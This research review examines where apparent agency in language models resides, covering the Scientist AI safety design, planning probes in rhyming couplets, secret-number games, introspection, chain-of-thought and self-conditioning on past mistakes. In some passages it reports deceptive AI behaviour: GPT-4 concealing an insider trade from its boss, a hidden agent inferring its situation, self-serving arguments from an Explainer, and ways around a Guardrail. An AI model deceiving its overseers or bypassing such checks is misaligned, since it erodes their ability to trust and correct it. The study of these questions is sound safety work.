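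Statelessness alone doesn't stop a system from pursuing a goal. A chess engine given only the current position, with no record of its earlier moves, can still play a whole game toward checkmate, because the goal of winning is built into its fixed program and the board records its progress. A stateless Predictor could pursue a goal in the same way if training had put one into its weights and the queries described the current situation. Statelessness prevents commitments from building up in the text during use, but only training can keep a goal out of the weights. Bengio and colleagues (2026) call statelessness just "a further mitigation".

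The query can also give the model information about its situation or about earlier queries. The 2025 paper warns that a hidden agent might work out its situation from details in the question, and recommends that the question either omit references to the AI or state that the AI is disconnected from the world. In the 2026 paper, the Guardrail's context can include past queries. A Guardrail may need this history to notice manipulation spread over many replies, but the history could also help a flawed Predictor keep its errors consistent.

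### Where sampling comes back

A single forward pass is often too little computation for a hard question, as the cup-tracking problem showed. The Scientist AI therefore has a second component, the Explainer, which writes statements that may be relevant to the query. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might write possible steps of a proof. The Predictor then scores those statements, and the system averages over the results. Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer the generator and the Predictor the estimator.

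Suppose someone asks whether a bridge can carry a truck, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the steel is corroded". The Predictor gives this a probability of .2. It gives the bridge a .50 chance of holding if the steel is corroded and .95 if it isn't. The answer is then

.2 × .50 + .8 × .95 = .86

With a long list of statements, the system can't work through every combination. Instead, it samples whether each statement is true, using the Predictor's probabilities, and computes the answer for that case. It repeats this and averages the answers. In this example, ten samples would typically give an answer within about 6 percentage points of .86.

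A persona that wrote "I found no corrosion" would treat the bridge as 95 percent likely to be safe from then on. The Scientist AI also conditions on a sampled "no corrosion", but only as one case, which it averages with another sample in which there is corrosion. This avoids self-delusion, because the system never treats its own sample as evidence about the steel. It can also discard the samples once it has an answer.

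The difference shrinks as the number of samples falls. With one sample, the answer would be either .50 or .95, and the system would have committed itself much as a persona does. The difference would disappear if the code saved "no corrosion" and added it to later queries as a fact.

The Explainer's choice of statements is another weak point. For an ideal Predictor, the average would be the same whatever the Explainer proposed. But He and colleagues found that written reasoning tended to strengthen the view a model started with. If a trained Predictor had the same weakness, an Explainer that kept proposing reassuring statements could raise the answer, even if every statement was true.

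Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. The comparison is imperfect because a formal proof verifier can check each step exactly, while the Predictor only estimates. Bengio and colleagues add that training penalizes sets of statements whose probabilities are inconsistent, so a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion should increase the loss. People can also read the statements, unlike a network's activations.

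### Answers that change what they predict

A Predictor that never reads its own answers can still affect the world, because people read them. Suppose a bank has a .1 chance of failing if the published forecast is below .5. If the forecast is .5 or higher, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to .9. Forecasts of .1 and .9 would both be accurate, so a system rewarded only for accuracy could give either, even though the second would make the bank much more likely to fail.

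LawZero's solution is to ask the Predictor counterfactual questions, an idea from Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's 2017 work on AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions. In one version, the question assumes that nobody will see the answer. The Predictor then outputs .1, and it gains nothing from trying to influence customers, because an answer nobody sees can't affect them.

The drawback is that people read the answer, and their response can change the outcome. Suppose a road has a .9 chance of a traffic jam if drivers hear no forecast, but only a .1 chance if they hear a forecast of .5 or more, because they take another route. A Predictor's forecast is .9 if it is calculated as if nobody will hear it, but publishing that forecast makes it wrong.

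Another version avoids this by specifying the answer in the question: if the system were to publish q, what would the probability of the event be? Training treats publishing q as an intervention, so q tells the Predictor nothing about the past. The code around the Predictor can try different values of q and look for one that remains correct after publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(published answer = q))

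For the bank, this gives .1 and .9. For the road, no value works. The closest is .5, which would still be off by .4. The code could publish .5 or give no answer.

When several values work, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing among them with a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the answer that commits least about the future. That rule doesn't settle the bank's case if commitment means distance from .5, because .1 and .9 are equally far away. Bengio and colleagues allow the code to pick the safer answer, as long as it follows explicit rules that people have audited. The system then steers the outcome, but the preference is written in code that people can inspect.

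The model must also answer counterfactual questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. A scenario that contradicts the training data raises the problem of zero-probability contexts again. For such cases, the 2025 paper proposes that a second copy of the Scientist AI check whether releasing the answer could cause harm.

### Agents built from queries

Someone could still use the Predictor to build an agent. For the traveler whose train to Rome has been canceled, a short program could list her options, get the Predictor's probability that she reaches Rome under each, and carry out the one with the highest probability. If waiting for the train scores .1 and taking a bus scores .8, the program sends her to the bus station. It then adds what happened to the context and queries the Predictor again.

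This system keeps looking for another way to reach its goal when its plan fails, so it passes the test for goal-directed behavior that a merely consistent persona might fail. It does this without sampling any text. The loop that makes it an agent runs through the program and the world, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account, and its goal is written in the program's code.

Bengio and colleagues concede that such a system may be agentic even if its Predictor isn't. They see an advantage in having the goal in code that people can read and audit, with a Guardrail checking each action. But their safety bound doesn't cover agents built this way, and an outsider with access to the Predictor could leave out the Guardrail. The 2025 paper describes this as a form of misuse that could also happen by accident, and says technical measures alone can't prevent it.

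A program without a goal of its own could repeatedly query the system for what an expert would do next. Each answer could be a factual statement about a person, but carrying out the answers in turn would reproduce the expert's behavior, including the expert's aims. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore allow only factual queries and bar questions about how agents behave. They give the example of asking what an expert chemist would do to synthesize LSD. A user could avoid the ban by asking which reaction gives the best yield, so Fornasiere and colleagues also want another copy of the system to block answers likely to cause significant harm.

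That ban can't apply inside the system, because a Guardrail that oversees an AI agent has to predict what people and other agents will do. It would also exclude many useful questions, such as how drivers will react to a new toll.

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the related concern that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might describe steps that include building an AI agent. The Predictor only returns probabilities, but the Explainer could propose such a plan, and the Predictor could correctly rate it as likely to work. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that requests for plans could bring back the risks of goal-seeking systems. Their defense is again to estimate the harm before releasing the answer, which depends on the Guardrail correctly predicting what the plan would lead to.

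### Learning without acting

The same post argues that a system that can't act will understand the world less well. Observing that two things occur together doesn't show which one causes the other, and experiments are the usual way to find out. It predicts that laboratories that let their systems explore will stay ahead.

Part of this objection can be answered, because a system can learn from an experiment it didn't run. If the data include a randomized drug trial and a description of how doctors assigned the treatment, the Predictor can learn from that intervention as a reader of the report would. It is still at a disadvantage because it can't choose the next experiment. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over both and doesn't seek a test to decide between them.

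In the 2025 paper's proposal, a separate component would choose experiments, favoring those expected to reduce uncertainty about the competing theories. A Guardrail would screen them, and people would run them and add the results to the data. Bengio and colleagues note that even for this component, tampering with the source of the data might be easier than learning something new. They propose to exclude such tampering from the experiments it can suggest and to treat the AI's computations as outside the world the AI models.

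## Are plans held in the text or inside the network?

When a character writes "I'll take the train", the plan is in the text, and the sampling loop was needed to produce it. But a network might work out where a sentence is heading before the loop samples its first word. A plan could then exist after a single forward pass, and less of the apparent agency would depend on the loop. Researchers have looked for such plans mainly in rhyming verse, because a writer has to think of the rhyme before the end of the line to lead up to it.

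### A rhyme chosen before the line

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can write the second line of a couplet. The model can improvise, adding one word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it can plan, choosing the rhyming word first and then the other words to fit. Both methods can produce the same line, so researchers have to look at the activations to tell them apart.

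In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for plans inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each tend to appear with a particular concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

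The researchers then changed these features to test their effect. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that suppressing "rabbit" made the model end the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When the researchers planted the word "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", the model wrote a line that ended in "green". When they planted words in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the planted word in 70 percent of cases. In the carrot couplet, the change worked only when made at the line break.

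This is good evidence that a plan can exist before the loop has written any of it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their tool missed some plans. Maar and colleagues add that outsiders can't repeat the study because the model is closed.

"Rabbit" and "habit" were also active at the same time, which looks more like two candidates than a final choice. The words sampled next could still favor either one.

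### How far ahead open models plan

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with a simpler method called steering. To make a model rhyme with "pain" instead of "sick", they averaged its activations at the end of 85 first lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They added 1.5 times the difference to the activations of one token at the end of a new first line.

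In nearly every model, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as it normally ended with the correct one. The words before the rhyme changed as well. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The researchers also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words in the line must have made that rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan, though less than larger models do.

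The steering results have another possible explanation. In most of these models, steering worked only when applied to the last word of the first line. It may have just changed the word the model had to rhyme with, much as editing the text would.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether plans are held in the text or inside the network by copying activations from one couplet into another. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the activations at the line break switched the rhyme in up to 63 percent of runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 78. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the same replacement had almost no effect, but replacing the activations at the rhyme word did switch the rhyme. These two models evidently drew on the first line when generating the rhyme, so they used only information already in the text.

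Ma and Rui also trained probes, small programs that read information out of a network's activations. In all three models, the probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, even though two of the models didn't use that information there. Finding a plan with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. The network must represent a later word in a way that causes that word to appear, and the representation must also shape the words leading up to it. If a network represents "Austin" as soon as it processes "The capital of Texas", that alone doesn't meet the second condition, because the network doesn't need "Austin" to write the next word, "is".

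Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test starts with "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because the word after it is "accountant". The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. The probability of "an" fell when Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned word, and rose when they multiplied those features by five in cases where a model had failed.

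The same models planned much less in couplets. Steering the rhyme features made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent. But the rest of the steered line didn't help them reach the new rhyme, since a steered model was just as likely to produce it after the words of the original line. The larger models typically started the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme from the first line near the end. The main exceptions were short phrases such as "in the night", where some features promoted "night" a few words early.

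Hanna and Ameisen's couplet results appear to conflict with those of Maar and colleagues because the two teams asked different questions. Maar and colleagues showed that a line contains some trace of its intended rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that this trace was too weak to help a model that was already being pushed toward that rhyme. Both findings are consistent with a network that weakly favors a rhyme from the beginning of the line but does most of the computation for it late in the line.

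There is even less evidence of planning in ordinary prose. Ma and Rui had models continue passages from a large collection of text, then trained probes to predict tokens further and further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes did far better on the rhymes in the couplets, which were also about eight tokens past the line break. Models apparently look that far ahead when the form of the text requires it.

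These distances are far too short for a plan such as getting a character from Oslo to Rome. The strongest current models may plan further ahead, though, because planning increased with size in these experiments and the largest open model had 70 billion parameters. In Gemma 3, the rhyme could be read better from the line break than from the next token, and this gap grew from .11 at 1 billion parameters to .38 at 27 billion.

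### How training prepares for later tokens

Pretraining rewards a network for computing activations that help with later predictions, but not for writing tokens that make later ones easier to predict. Attention lets the network use activations from the fifth token when it predicts the twentieth. If that prediction is wrong, training traces the error back through the computations that contributed to it and adjusts them, including those at the fifth token.

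In an example from the forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a network begins to retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as the name appears, although the next word is probably just "is". The post argues that a network with limited capacity will even give up some accuracy on the next token if this improves its later predictions.

A commenter on the post describes a toy model with three parts, where x is the text so far and z₁ and z₂ are the next two items:

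y = f(x)

z₁ = g₁(y)

z₂ = g₂(y, z₁)

Training adjusts f to reduce the errors in both predictions, but adjusts g₁ to reduce only the error in the first. During training, g₂ receives the correct z₁ from the training text, whatever g₁ predicted.

Suppose x is 10, and the next two items are the tenth and eleventh Fibonacci numbers, 55 and 89. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two, so g₂ could easily compute 89 if it also had the ninth, 34. In principle, g₁ could supply it by outputting 55.0000000000034, with the 34 hidden in the decimals. Training won't teach it this, because any departure from 55 counts as an error and g₂ never receives g₁'s output. But f can put the 34 into y, where g₂ can use it without making the text less accurate. Pretraining thus teaches a network to prepare for later text in its activations, but not in its output.

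To test how much this preparation matters, the post's author trained transformers in which gradients couldn't flow back through attention. There were four of these and four ordinary models, all trained on the same data, with sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The restriction made little difference to the smallest model and hurt the larger ones more. The author gives no figures and warns against treating these preliminary experiments as strong evidence.

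Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a model to plan than pretraining does, because the model trains on its own samples. In pretraining, if the network fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an" at the next position. In reinforcement learning, the network has to continue from its own "a". Reinforcement learning also rewards useful notes in the text, so it could strengthen both plans written in the text and plans held inside the network.

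### A choice that nobody wrote down

A rhyme follows from the first line, so the network can work it out again in every run. In a game of twenty questions, the player has to choose arbitrarily among several objects that would do. As the teapot example showed, regenerating the final answer can reveal whether a model had picked an object.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game that tests whether a model chooses a secret number before it is asked to reveal it. The user asks the model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". The code uses temperature 0 until the user asks for the number, so every game has the same text and activations up to that point. It then samples the answer at a higher temperature. If the answers differ between games, the model can't have chosen the number earlier.

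As with the teapot, identical answers wouldn't prove that the model had already chosen a number, because its preference for that number may arise only when it processes the question. In an earlier experiment, Luo and colleagues branched a guessing game at different turns and asked for the secret each time. The answers drifted, and they concluded that the model's belief about the secret was changing. Shkolnikov disputes this for the same reason, arguing that the answers show only what the model favors once someone has asked.

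*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* reports five such games, played in Turkish against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. The game was Bulls-and-Cows, in which the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. The researchers checked every answer against all 27,216 possible numbers.

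In all five games, the assistant claimed to have chosen a number and then contradicted itself, first between the fourth and seventh turns. It also rejected a guess that was the only number still compatible with its answers. At the end, it either named a number that contradicted most of what it had said or claimed to have forgotten.

The assistant had nowhere to keep an arbitrary choice that it hadn't written down, which is a better argument that there was no number than its contradictions are. A host who had a number could also contradict themselves by miscounting the digits or mishearing a guess. Hidden reasoning could hold the number, but many systems discard it after each reply. Some newer systems keep it, but the model still has to write the number there.

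A simulation in the same paper shows how hard it is to play without a number. After four answers from an honest host, typically only five numbers remain possible, so most answers to the next guess would be wrong. The researchers simulated hosts without a secret that took the earlier answers into account only some of the time:

| Share of answers that take the earlier ones into account | Games with a contradiction |
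| --- | --- |
| 100% | None |
| 95% | 12% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 0% | 79% by the fifth turn, all by the seventh |

The host in the first row never picks a number, but its games look just like an honest host's. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average with either one. A host that hasn't picked a number can also cheat without contradicting itself. Games became 41 percent longer when it always gave the answer that left the most numbers possible.

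Consistent answers therefore don't prove that a model has committed to anything. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a twenty-questions test in which the model is asked to pick a secret word from a list and loses if it contradicts itself. A model that never picked a word but kept perfect track of its answers would win every time.

The rhyme and number experiments are compatible. A network can hold a plan that follows from the text, such as "rabbit", and could hold a fixed favorite, such as always choosing 7, but it can't hold the result of a random draw that never became a token. When the text leaves several options open and runs diverge, the difference has to come from the sampling loop.

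### Plans that only look deceptive

The distinction matters most when a model seems to have planned to deceive someone. Shkolnikov imagines a program that flips two coins to complete the sentence "I will or will not trade on insider information, and I will or will not admit it." A quarter of the time, the result is "I will trade on insider information, and I will not admit it," which looks like a scheme even though the two coin flips are independent.

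In one experiment, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip, and then hid the tip from its boss. Shkolnikov points out that the researchers sampled the text at temperature 0.9 and that each evasive sentence became input for the next. The finished conversation can't show whether a plan to hide the tip existed when the model made the trade.

Shkolnikov suggests looking at the model's scores for the possible reports before the loop draws one. If the model has made the trade and scores a denial above an admission, it favors a falsehood that protects its gains. If it also scores a false confession highest when it hasn't traded, it may favor false answers in general. Checking the probabilities once can distinguish the model's preference from an unlucky draw, but it doesn't show where the preference came from. In the GPT-4 experiment, the prompt supplied both the role and the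 pressure to make money.

### A word put into the model's mouth

A network that keeps a record of what it was about to write could later check its words against that record. Anthropic tested this in 2025 and reported the results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Researchers showed a Claude model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Instead of letting it answer, they inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When they asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident.

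Next, they kept the text the same and added an activation pattern for "bread" before the inserted word. The model now often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. They tried 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern afterward, while the model was processing the question about its intention, didn't have the same effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, showed the effect most strongly.

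The paper suggests that the network compares the word with its earlier prediction of what the assistant would say. Kadavath and colleagues noted that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from other people's. A comparison like this would give it an indirect way, but would test only whether the word was expected. The model might therefore classify its own word as someone else's if sampling happened to draw a very unlikely one, or classify a likely word that a user had inserted as its own.

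By this standard, the model treats some of its text as its own act, since its answer depends on a trace of what it was about to output. Ortega and colleagues recommend that a model also stop treating such text as evidence about the world, but the experiment didn't test whether this model does.

The experiment also shows that later passes use earlier activations instead of recomputing everything from the text. A second copy of the model, given only the text, would presumably have disowned "bread". The two copies would agree in normal use, and could differ here only because the researchers had added something that wasn't in the text.

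The paper's stated limitations are that it used few prompts, that models never encounter such planted patterns in training, and that the patterns may carry other meanings. In a related test, Opus 4.1 detected and named a planted concept only about 20 percent of the time, though it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated that test with large open models and found that the models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably name the concept. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

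Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detected planted concepts best when playing a trained assistant persona, which suggests that post-training matters a great deal to this ability. If the same is true of inserted words, a model's sense of which words are its own may be partly a feature of that persona.

### What written reasoning adds

A model may work out its answer while writing a chain of thought, or the chain of thought may only describe an answer that the network had already reached. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. This suggests that the answer was shaping the reasoning before the answer appeared in the text.

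Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested when a model's final answer becomes readable in its activations. At each point in the written reasoning, they used a probe to predict the answer from the activations. The study covered 12 kinds of task and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning.

In one task, Parity, models had to determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The whole list is in the prompt, so the answer is fixed from the start. The models counted the digits one by one in writing, and the probe did no better than chance until they had counted the last one, when its accuracy rose above 90 percent. In another task, models had to determine whether two points belong to the same loop of arrows, and the answer became readable only once the model had written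 out a complete path or loop.

A probe can miss information that the network has in another form. But the models also did little better than chance on these two tasks when they answered without written reasoning. Together, the results make it likely that the models relied on the written steps to reach their answers. If someone changed "even so far" to "odd so far" halfway through the reasoning, a model that relied on the text should reach the opposite answer.

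For easier questions, though, the probe could often find a rough indication of the answer near the beginning, but its prediction became stable only near the end. Xu and colleagues used such signals to decide when to skip reasoning. With Qwen3-32B, they could skip it for up to 16.2 percent of questions, which lowered accuracy by 0.03. Much of the text was also unnecessary. The smaller model wrote roughly a tenth as much as the Qwen3 models, with similar accuracy overall and better results on the three tasks that most clearly required several steps.

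How much a model gains from reasoning in writing thus depends on how many steps must be done in sequence. It gains almost nothing when one pass is enough, while on Parity written reasoning replaces guessing with a reliable method. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a related limit called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps. They calculated upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a program that calculates them for other networks.

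Better training can't close the gap entirely, because a theorem in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) rules out compressing the reasoning for a serial task into a few tokens. Filler tokens don't help either. But the theorem doesn't require every chain of reasoning to be long, and models can learn to drop the parts that a single pass can handle.

As with the cup-tracking transformer, the size of this gap measures what a model can compute, not whether it pursues a goal. A model could pursue a goal without any written reasoning. For example, it might steer every conversation toward buying a particular car while choosing each word in a single pass. Written reasoning might make it better at selling the car, because it could compare several approaches before replying, but the model would already have the preference for selling it.

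## What happens when a model reads its own mistakes and habits?

After each pass through the network, the loop adds the sampled token to the text the network reads next. The views disagree about how strongly and why these tokens affect what the model writes. After a model makes three arithmetic mistakes, for example, it might infer that the text comes from someone who is bad at arithmetic and make more, much as the predictor in the two-author story inferred a bold author. Or it might reuse words and patterns from the text without inferring anything about an author. Only inference could build up a character, though the repetition that copying produces can look like one.

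In an early study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often answered wrongly in their first words. The models then supported the wrong answer with further false claims. When the researchers showed them those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67 percent of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87 percent. The models could often recognize a claim as false, yet they still made it to support an answer they had already written.

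This fits the account of self-delusion, in which a model treats its own answer as if it came from someone who knew. But the models in this study had also answered before writing out any reasoning, so part of the problem was that the first answer was a guess.

### Running totals with a false history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how past mistakes affect a model by rewriting its earlier answers. Their task needs almost no knowledge and no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and writes the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is "doubt", worth −64, the right answer is −7.

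The main experiment used seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

A small, constant error rate would also ruin long runs. If each step is right with probability p, a run of H steps is right with probability p^H, so half of all runs survive to

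H = ln(.5) / ln(p)

This gives 69 steps when p is .99 and 693 steps when p is .999. But the models' error rate rose as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues judged each turn by whether the model had correctly updated the total it wrote just before, so the rise doesn't come from early mistakes making every later total wrong.

The rise could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length matters. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. They call this second influence the self-conditioning effect.

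Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so scale had nearly eliminated the drop in accuracy caused by length alone. Their accuracy still dropped when the history contained mistakes.

It is unlikely that the models noticed the mistakes and went back to the true total, which the measure would count as another error. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reach 80 percent accuracy when a turn contained two words instead of one, so they could hardly have recalculated a hundred turns.

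### Reasoning before each answer

Qwen3 models can also write out reasoning before they answer, and the software then removes that reasoning from the history. With reasoning switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many mistakes the researchers had put in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The first version of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* states that thinking models "do not self-condition", while the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version says only that thinking "mitigates" the effect. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because reasoning didn't help in every form. When the researchers asked Gemma 3 models to think step by step, the models stopped doing so as soon as their history showed answers without reasoning. The researchers therefore had to leave written reasoning in the history, and when that reasoning contained mistakes,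 accuracy fell as before.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the Qwen3 result. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text, or removing the old reasoning may have left them less to imitate. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 tests differed in both respects, so they can't show which difference matters.

Another remedy, asking models to check their previous total, had mixed results, and the Qwen3 models often made new mistakes while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context window improved accuracy considerably. This works here because the model needs only the latest total, but a model writing a detective story would need the first chapters to keep the plot consistent.

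Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to a drift toward "a personality that makes errors". Direct copying can't easily explain it, since the next total is usually a number that hasn't appeared yet. But the effect could arise without the model inferring a careless author. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and a history full of wrong totals gives them examples where the total need not match the dictionary. Running the same test with the wrong totals attributed to another speaker would help separate these explanations.

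Artificial tasks like this one don't show how often the effect matters in practice. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks, looking for runs in which an agent kept repeating or building on its own mistakes. They estimated that such runs made up 20 percent of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33 percent on WebShop (shopping tasks) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These are judgments from reading the records, and nobody reran the tasks with the mistakes removed.

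### The command that has just failed

In some cases copying explains nearly everything. When an agent's command fails, the scaffold usually adds the command and the error message to the text so the model can learn from the failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured whether small models do learn from it.

The study covered six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In a simulated office with twelve tools, each model was given a fixed situation and a fixed faulty command, such as one with a missing argument. Gumaan used one-shot probability queries to score four candidates for the next command, which were the faulty one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The faulty command's average probability among the four was .06 before the attempt and .54 after the text recorded that it had failed.

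| Model | Before the failure | After the failure | Greedy decoding repeats it exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-135M | .14 | .88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | .12 | .75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | .01 | .60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | .01 | .30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | .01 | .25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | .05 | .48 | 27% |

The record of a failure does two things. It puts the words of the command into the text, and it tells the model that the command didn't work. Gumaan separated them by scoring the faulty command after three different texts:

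- **A** contains no attempt.
- **B** contains the attempt and a neutral reply that the call was recorded.
- **C** contains the attempt and the error message.

If L is the log-probability of the faulty command, the total change splits into two parts:

L(C) − L(A) = [L(B) − L(A)] + [L(C) − L(B)]

The first part measures the effect of having the command in the text, and the second measures what the error message adds. The total averaged 17.4 nats, or about one nat per token of the command. Each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The command's presence accounted for 14.5 nats, or 83 percent of the total.

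In the office, the error message made repetition slightly more likely still, although it should have made it less likely. This may be because the message mentioned the tool and the argument again. In a second test, three of the models had to repair faulty Python programs. There the error message slightly lowered the probability of the faulty program, but the program's presence in the text raised that probability far more.

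These results are hard to explain as inference about an author. A person has more reason to try booking a meeting again after reading an error message than after reading that the meeting is booked. Yet in five of the six models, replacing the error message with a report of success changed the log-probability of another attempt by less than one nat.

If a recorded failure suggests a careless author, it should make other wrong commands more likely too. Gumaan tested this in two of the models by recording the failure of a different wrong command and scoring the original one. The original command's log-probability was 13.7 nats lower than when the text recorded its own failure. The two commands shared most of their tokens, so even some of the remaining effect was probably copying.

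Gumaan also replaced the failed command with a bare note that the first attempt had failed. In the same two models, this lowered the log-probability of the command by 18.6 nats, nearly the whole effect. The note still identified the failed attempt as the model's own, so a model that had inferred a careless author from the failed command should still have inferred one from the note.

### When deleting the mistake makes things worse

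In these tests Gumaan chose the faulty commands, and most were ones the model was unlikely to write. The results were different when a model made its own mistakes. Qwen2.5-0.5B worked through 24 tasks of up to six steps with greedy decoding, and Gumaan counted how many of its failed commands exactly repeated an earlier failure:

| What happens after a failed command | Exact repeats among failed commands |
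| --- | --- |
| The scaffold deletes it from the text | 80% |
| The scaffold records it with the error message | 31% |
| The scaffold replaces it with a short description | 16% |
| The scaffold records it but blocks the model from writing it again | 8% |

Deleting the mistake was the worst option because it returned the model to the text that had produced the mistake. Under greedy decoding, the same text leads to the same command. The 80 percent figure is close to the maximum, since the first failure in a run can't be a repeat.

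A record of the failed command encourages copying, but this model was still less likely to get stuck with that record than without it. The deletion result also supports the view that the loop reveals what the network already contains, because removing the sampled text did not remove the model's preference for the wrong command. That preference came from the model's weights and the rest of the prompt. None of the changes that cut repetition raised the share of tasks the model completed.

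These figures need further tests before they can be applied to large models, since the largest model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters. Within each family, the bigger model showed a weaker effect. A line fitted through all six models puts the effect at zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out, and Gumaan warns against relying on it. Repetition also weakened with model size in Schmied and colleagues' bandit experiments.

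The effect that Sinha and colleagues found persists in models more than a hundred times as large as Gumaan's largest. If word-for-word copying fades with size and sensitivity to past mistakes doesn't, the two probably have different causes. Self-conditioning therefore can't be entirely inference about a persona, and it probably isn't entirely copying either. Neither explanation, in its simplest form, fits Kumaran and colleagues' result, because Gemma 3 held on to its own answers when they were visible but readily changed wrong ones that the researchers had substituted.

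### Leaving out a model's earlier replies

Chatbots normally reread the whole conversation before each reply, including their own earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how much those replies contribute. They took real conversations from two public collections and had four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answer the users' messages with different parts of the history missing. GPT-5 then compared the answers with those based on the full conversation.

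| What the model sees besides the latest message | Answers compared with the full conversation |
| --- | --- |
| All user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often as good or better |
| Only the previous message and reply | Often as good |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Somewhat lower quality, but about equally on topic |
| Nothing | Much worse |

In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the original chatbot, not the model being tested. When each model instead built up a history of its own replies, its answers were often about as good without those replies as with them.

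Part of the reason is that many messages don't depend on what came before. Huang and colleagues classified 36.4 percent of the later user messages as self-contained. Others refer only to something the user wrote, such as a passage pasted in at the start. But if a user asks about "the second reference" in a list the chatbot wrote, the model needs that list to answer.

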